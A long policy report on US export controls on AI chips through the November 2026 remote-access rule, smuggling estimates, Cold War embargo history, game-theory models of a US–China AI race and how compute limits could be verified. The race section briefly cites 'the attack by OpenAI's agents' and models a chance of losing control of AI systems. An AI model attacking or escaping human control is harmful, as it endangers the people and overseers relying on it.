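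Restrictions on services can work faster than restrictions on machines. The October 2022 rules also stopped Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories within days.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 BIS required licences for chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but the same processing speed as its restricted chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the emphasis on connection speed was a mistake, and that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips, even if this was very inefficient.

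BIS corrected the first mistake in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and added one for performance density, which measures processing power relative to chip size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The new rules covered the H800. BIS also extended licence requirements to more than 40 other countries to make smuggling harder. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory.

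In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies and other organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need special licences. Most were Chinese, but CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that some were from Japan, South Korea and Singapore and were included because they might pass goods on.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed AI chips across most of the world. The United States and 18 allies could have bought as many as they wanted. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have got almost none. Each remaining country would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, a measure of processing power, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

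Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the guidance BIS issued instead, which warned exporters to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might have military uses. BIS did not ban such rentals outright, and the overseas rental trade kept growing.

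### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and extended the restrictions from a chip's location to the company that uses it.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

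TPP stands for total processing performance. The formula for a chip is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-add operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

The 2 is there because each multiply-add consists of two calculations. Including the length of the numbers makes chips easier to compare, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-adds a second on 8-bit numbers:

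2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing the threshold by this figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit once it has 758 H100s. The National Law Review calculates that five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, with 72 processors each, would also exceed it. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

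Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that work as one system. Centres that run separately and each stay below the limit could still serve Chinese customers, but would be of little use for one large training run. The rule also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, as The National Law Review points out, because their chips have not been exported.

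Data centre owners and operators may need a licence, as well as exporters. If a foreign data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator has to apply. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides each application individually. According to WilmerHale, American-owned data centres abroad get no exemption from this part of the rule.

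Exporters must also find out who their customers' customers are by asking a data centre for the results of its own checks, including whether Chinese owners control any of its clients. If the centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows about a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Computing used only to recommend products, videos or other content is exempt, as long as the exporter reports it. ByteDance could therefore rent chips abroad to choose which videos people see, but not to train a chatbot on the same scale.

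The separate licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also covers Brazil. It applies even to purely local customers, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling in these countries unusually high. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the rule's own summary names only the other five countries. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

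The rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after investigators discovered that a Huawei AI system contained a processor TSMC had made for that customer.

### Doubts about the law

The rule's legal basis may be its weakest part. American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country, but when a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not move. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity is not exporting, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

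BIS had asked Congress for clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate foreigners' use of American chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the November rule without the bill. Opponents could reasonably argue that BIS would not have wanted a new law if it already had the power.

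BIS also claims that some of this trade has been illegal since 2023. A rule of that year required licences for exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and the bureau now says that this included a Chinese customer who remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". They seem weaker than that, given the bureau's own advice on cloud computing.

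A foreign operator may comply anyway. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, companies have few ways to challenge BIS's decisions in court. Even if BIS had no power over the rental itself, it could refuse to license the operator's next shipment of chips, which its data centre needs.

### What the embargo on the Soviet bloc achieved

During the Cold War the United States and its allies ran a much longer technology embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses that members would not sell to communist countries. Members had to agree unanimously on what to list, and any member could block an exception. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced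 the lists under its own laws.

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the best-known study of CoCom, distinguishes between two American aims: economic warfare (a broad embargo to weaken the whole Soviet economy) and a narrower strategic embargo on goods that would help the Soviet armed forces. Western European governments accepted the broad embargo only briefly, while they depended on American aid and the Korean War made the threat feel immediate. In 1954 they secured sharp cuts to the lists of embargoed goods. Mastanduno found that the narrower embargo lasted because the allies agreed with its purpose, and that it worked best when Washington followed its own rules. In the 1970s the United States weakened it by seeking more exceptions than any other member.

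CoCom also targeted China, and from 1952 its members applied a stricter embargo to it than to the Soviet Union, until Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed. In *Economic Cold War* (2001), the historian Shu Guang Zhang argued that the embargo hurt China more than many people had assumed. The embargo made China rely heavily on the Soviet Union for goods and technology, which added to the strain between them. Export restrictions can evidently have important effects that have little to do with the listed goods.

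How much CoCom delayed Soviet technology is still disputed. In the late 1960s Soviet leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which IBM had begun delivering in 1965, and the first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s. By the 1980s Western experts generally thought Soviet computing was many years behind. The embargo made it harder to buy modern equipment in quantity, and spies could steal a sample machine more easily than the ability to manufacture it reliably. But Soviet industry had other problems that would have held it back anyway. Miller blames political interference, dependence on military customers and the lack of an international supply chain. These problems offer little guidance about China, whose technology companies sell to a huge civilian market and trade with most of the world.

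A breach of the embargo shows how hard it is to measure a delay. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping ship propellers, with control equipment from Norway's Kongsberg. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. Critics replied that the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

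The embargo was also expensive. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. It recommended shorter lists of controlled goods and closer cooperation with allies.

CoCom was rather late to recognize that manufacturing knowledge and key production equipment deserved more protection than most finished products, as a Pentagon advisory panel led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued in 1976. The current restrictions on ASML's machines follow the same reasoning. But unlike most of the products Bucy had in mind, a finished AI chip can be used immediately to build something dangerous, so it makes sense to restrict both the chips and the means of making them.

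### Allies with different interests

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over one another's sales, so it does little to restrict China. The United States has therefore had to negotiate directly with the countries that matter most, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. In 2023, both agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, months after the United States had done so.

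Allied companies had a lot to lose from restricting exports to China. It accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, as Chinese factories bought older machines that the Dutch government still allowed. Washington has used both rewards and threats to get its allies to restrict exports too. According to the CSIS analysis of the December 2024 rules, they exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar restrictions. The threat is the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict many of the allies' companies' products without the allies' consent.

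The South-East Asian countries in the November rule have less reason to help. Malaysia and Thailand want the investment that data centres bring, and they do not share Washington's fear of Chinese AI, whereas CoCom's members regarded the Soviet Union as a common enemy. The United States can still get these countries to cooperate because nobody else can supply comparable chips in large numbers, but this advantage will shrink if Huawei starts exporting good chips.

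### Leaks

Restrictions have not stopped American chips from reaching China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all China's AI compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of the range, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

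Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed it was happening, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

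Remote access also adds to China's AI compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of that compute. One Singaporean company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under the licences Washington began to allow in December 2025.

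Critics can cite these figures as evidence that the ban has failed, because it misses so many chips. Supporters can use the same figures to argue that it has worked fairly well despite poor enforcement, since American developers still have far more compute, and that better enforcement would achieve more.

By ChinaTalk's figures, each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds about three months to the lead. This allows a rough estimate of what better enforcement would add. If China lost a third of its compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 16 to 24, and the lead would grow by about two months. If China lost half, the ratio would rise to 32, and the lead would grow by about three months. The effect would come slowly because smuggled chips already in China will work for years, and Chinese chips might replace some of the missing ones. Better enforcement seems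 worth having, but it would not by itself produce the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### Better methods and weaker chips

Another objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need four halvings, or about 32 months, before it could match the leader's present model without any more chips. More chips or help from the leader's published work would shorten that time.

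But the leader can use better methods too, and it has more chips to run them on, so better methods need not shrink the gap between the two countries, even as they bring any particular capability within the follower's reach. How much they weaken the case for restrictions depends on what Washington wants. Restrictions can keep helping for as long as they hold if the goal is to keep American models ahead of China's. If the goal is to prevent China from ever having a model that can find serious flaws in the world's software, they can only delay it, though the delay is still useful if people use it to repair the software.

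Hardware still seems to be the chokepoint for Chinese AI, although Chatham House, a London research institute, claims it no longer is. The price of H200 servers in China has tripled, and companies do not usually pay triple for something they can easily do without. Chinese models have also reportedly been delayed since the rental trade came under pressure.

A more modest version of the claim is convincing. Poe Zhao, who writes about Chinese technology, told AFP that Nvidia chips still make the best AI work "faster and easier, but they are no longer the only path". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that Chinese companies can afford to use domestic chips in larger numbers, partly because the state subsidises them. Needing more chips for the same work still raises costs, as supporters of restrictions intend. But companies can only buy more chips if enough are made, so the strength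 of the restrictions increasingly depends on how many Huawei and its suppliers can produce.

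## The case for negotiated limits

A shortage of chips may slow Chinese developers, but neither that nor competition from better American models makes Beijing feel safer. If each government pushes its developers forward mainly because it fears what the other country will build, a limit on both countries might reduce that fear, because each could slow down without giving the other the lead. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the idea in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also sees "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to the Associated Press article *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

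### States that frighten each other

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how two states can become enemies even if neither wants to attack. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and the state takes their new weapons as proof that it was right to worry. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes a spiral that can pull states with basically compatible goals into competition and even war.

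In Jervis's account, the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. AI clearly meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into its rival's, and an outsider cannot see which use its owner intends. It is less clear that AI favours attackers. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate nuclear submarines, but also the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger.

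The security dilemma explains a rivalry only if both states mainly want to be safe, since a government seeking dominance would treat its rival's restraint as an opportunity. Each side suspects the other of wanting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States. According to Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, China suspects that American talk of safety is a way to keep it in second place.

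In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies can share an interest in limiting their weapons. They wanted arms control to make war less likely and less destructive, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. A limit on AI could make war less likely by easing each side's fear of a sudden shift in power, and it could save both countries some of the cost of new data centres.

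States also seek limits that give them an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as a purpose of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration combined all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. An agreement that froze compute at today's levels would keep American developers far ahead, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to question Washington's motives.

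### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Theorists often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, each country either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is the American result, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each score one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise alone is worth little because each country would gain by breaking it.

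Now suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of an AI system, and that this would take 10 points off each country's result. On average, the risk lowers each country's result by 2 points unless both hold back.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is now a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare instead. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too, but only 2 by racing. If it expects China to race, it will race as well, because it would get 0 rather than the −1 it would get by holding back. Neither country wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back, so the difficulty is building that trust. With these numbers, a country should hold back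 if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 10%, and one government may put the risk below that threshold while the other puts it above. If Washington thinks the risk is 5%, it expects to score 3.5 by racing alone and will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing may think the risk is 20%, but it will race too if it expects Washington to, so the government with the lower estimate determines the outcome for both.

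Fear of losing also makes restraint harder to justify. Suppose a country considers being left behind a catastrophe and rates it at −7 instead of 1, before counting the risk of losing control. Even if it puts that risk at 20%, it should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will too. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was to fall behind.

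The American and Chinese governments now behave more as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump has pushed for faster development. Xi has stressed human control of AI, but Bresnick thinks Beijing is optimistic about managing the near-term risks. If both governments came to share Amodei's fears, they would be in a stag hunt. Evidence of danger, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents, could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if neither government came to trust the other's intentions more.

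*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argued that both games are usually poor models of international conflict and that theorists should study how states enforce agreements. The games also treat each country as one player. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* points out that competition prevents companies from slowing down, just as it does countries. A government that signed a limit would have to impose it on several competing developers at home.

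### How soon cheating must come to light

Countries that deal with each other for years can punish cheating, so an agreement can last even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a hypothetical example, a country that cheats gains 10 a month until its rival finds out, then loses 5 a month for 12 months while the rival punishes it.

| Months until discovery | Gain from cheating | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
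| 3 | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 60 | +30 |

Cheating benefits a state only if it stays hidden for more than six months, so inspectors only need to find most violations within that time.

The penalty also has to be believable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to preserve agreements. If a country expects its rival to punish it only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 30, and the gain from cheating exceeds it after three months.

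A country that secretly broke a limit on AI training might finish its model before anyone noticed. DeepSeek trained V3 in about eight weeks. Sanctions imposed after training would not take the model away.

### What inspections give away

Fear of cheating does not fully explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out to explain why states don't do this more often. In their model one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the watched state will keep its word if:

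[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the agreement saves the two states compared with its collapse.
- G is what successful cheating gains, compared with what the cheat would have after punishment.
- k is the cost of the secret effort.

The left side is what a state that cheats can expect to lose, since the agreement ends if the other state detects the effort or if a finished weapon reveals it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

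Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the agreement holds as long as the other state would detect at least a third of efforts in time. If the chance is 20%, the other state would have to detect about 88%, so monitoring must be much closer when a secret effort can succeed quickly.

Inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating, and Coe and Vaynman show that this can prevent an agreement. If they learned nothing else, some level of inspection would always be enough for an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people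 in inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the idea when they realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They devised a sensor for one Soviet factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the checks were good enough.

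### Technology with civilian uses

Civilian uses can make a technology harder to inspect. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies, asking how easily an outsider could tell each one's military version from its civilian version and how widely armies and the economy used it. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

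| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: limits that states could check in several ways | Warships and aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: hardly any limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. An inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to learn what it was for, and that access could expose many other military and commercial secrets. They suggest that states agree on how to use such technology instead of trying to limit who has it. Under such an agreement, however, a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

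Their argument is strongest against an agreement that bans military AI but allows civilian AI. A limit on all large training runs would not require inspectors to separate the two, but they would still have to distinguish training from other uses of the chips.

Like a battleship, a large data centre takes many months to build, is visible from space, and depends on important parts from a few factories. Foreign governments can therefore estimate how many a country has without its help. But the same chips can be used to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and satellite images can't show which they are being used for.

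Inspectors inside a data centre would come close to things that both countries want to hide. In an American one, these include the weights of unreleased models, which a follower would want to copy. In a Chinese one, an inventory would show which banned American chips had got in, and the serial numbers might help Washington trace the smugglers. Beijing would therefore have a reason to refuse inspections even if it had no secret training to hide, much as Saddam Hussein had a reason to refuse them when he had no secret weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press and civilian owners, so they would probably be riskier for the Chinese government than for the American one. American companies could still lose a great deal.

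Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that tells each side only whether the other is complying. That would solve the problem if both sides trusted the monitor.

### What to limit and how to check it

An agreement could limit the number of chips a country has, the compute its developers use for training, the models they release, or their use of AI to build better AI. Some of these limits would be much easier to check than others.

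| Limit | Checks available now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Counting by inspectors, cameras, sales records | Undeclared chips |
| Training compute | Billing records, electricity use, inspectors on site | Owners who disguise training as other work |
| Releases | Anyone can see a public release | Models that developers keep private |
| Automated AI research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost no way to observe it from outside |

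Stocks of AI chips are the best place to start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that they stay there. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips. A future chip could report its own position by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. It would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's position.

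Checking how owners use their chips is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use with 95% accuracy, but only when the owner cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

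Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its calculations. Ansari considers them a weak safeguard because engineers designed them for finding faults and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A tamper-resistant meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that the meter need not be tamper-proof as long as it shows that someone has tried to tamper with it, a principle nuclear inspectors also use.

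Scher and Thiergart describe some less elegant methods. A data centre could record every job its chips perform, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs, on a computer that both countries trusted with the data, to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also divide a data centre into groups of about 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. Each group could still send text to customers, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. This second method would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

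An agreement would have to limit post-training as well as pretraining, because OpenAI and Anthropic probably now use far more compute for post-training. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips.

Release limits would be the easiest to check and would address the danger that an open-weight model cannot be recalled once it spreads. But they would not stop a government from using an unreleased model, and developers could keep using private models to build better ones. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to delay that private use. Inspectors could check it only if they knew about every copy of a model and what each copy was doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one well-guarded, closely monitored data centre, though a determined government could hide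 a copy elsewhere. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers might be more useful, because dozens of researchers would know about a serious violation. These measures would probably work better in the United States than in China, where speaking out is more dangerous.

David Sacks told Fox News in September 2026 that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. He is largely right that we can't verify what a hostile owner does with its chips, but inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre by hand if both governments let them in.

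### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that believes superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitored those above 10²². Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³. People could keep using existing AI systems that were considered safe.

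Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so anyone cheating would have to hide many more. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that many calculations, so it would have been illegal.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check. Without this ban, the limit would soon become ineffective. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ calculations today would fit under the limit in two years. The coalition could respond to violations with sanctions and, in the worst cases, disable the data centres involved.

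The ban on research would be the hardest part to enforce, because ideas are much harder to track than chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI could last in the long run, because better methods will probably let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay that gives researchers time to make AI safer.

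Enforcement would be dangerous if the violator was China or the United States. No sensible government would lightly bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, and if everyone knows this, the threat will deter only weaker countries. The agreement would also stop developers in both countries from training new models anywhere near the size of their current best, which would wipe out much of the value investors see in those developers. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will does not exist. Bresnick says that even much milder binding rules are "currently off the table".

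Rendall and colleagues recommend that the two governments share research on how to keep AI under control, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its systems. The governments could start with this because it needs no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would not slow either country down, but it might make the race less dangerous.

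### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 rival powers agreed to limit the largest and most expensive weapons of their time. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were planning new battleships, and Japan was spending almost a third of its government's budget on its navy. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in service or under construction.

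The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This set a ratio of 5:5:3 between the three largest navies. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not build new capital ships for ten years, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew its delegates would accept less. In return for Japan accepting 60%, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters. China would probably want a similar concession before accepting an unequal limit on compute.

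The agreement needed no inspectors because no country could secretly build enough capital ships to matter. The ships took years to build, in shipyards that spies and journalists could watch. Small excesses in tonnage were harder to detect but made little difference. Attempts to limit armies and air forces failed, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain also resisted inspections because it wanted to hide that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

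The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade. The United States laid down no battleships between 1921 and 1937. But navies shifted their efforts to ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons but didn't limit their number, and all five powers built cruisers close to the maximum size. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser numbers in 1927, but the London treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. A cap on training compute could similarly encourage developers to work more on efficient methods and other areas outside the cap.

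Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation. After Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the London treaty over the navy's objections, a nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the next year. In December 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. Political upheaval at home helped to end arms control in Japan, though Vaynman argues that such upheaval can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

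In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, behind screens that hid its size from foreign observers. By then aircraft carriers were becoming more important. The Washington Naval Treaty had allowed Japan to build two, the Akagi and the Kaga, on the hulls of capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

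## What limits Chinese developers: chips, money or access to American models

A treaty capping compute or an export restriction would slow China's pace only if compute is what limits its developers. If money is scarcer, a foreign government could do more by helping its own companies take customers from Chinese ones. If Chinese developers mostly need answers from American models, OpenAI and Anthropic can slow them by cutting off access to those answers, without any new law. Developers can also use one resource to make up for another. A rich company can rent expensive chips, and a company with few chips can reduce the compute it needs by training on a better model's answers.

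### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from two to about eight months, largely because they measured different things. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates how long Chinese models take to match American scores. It separately compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country.

In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier in five fields. In July it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), which lists the American models with the most similar results. Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society essay, gives the lowest estimate but names no test to support it.

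| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, on an index of many tests | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, all fields | 6 months between releases |
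| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cyber tasks | 4 months between releases |
| Asia Society, 2026 | "Frontier" models | 2 to 3 months |

CAISI gives each model a score for ability and each task a score for difficulty. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the stronger model solves a task half the time, the weaker one solves it about once in 11 attempts.

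The same model can look close to the frontier or far behind it, depending on the choice of tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of one set of school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved them all, so the set was too easy to reveal a large gap. In PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

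Private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train for public ones, or their questions can end up in its training data by accident. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's own results, and it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model of its time.

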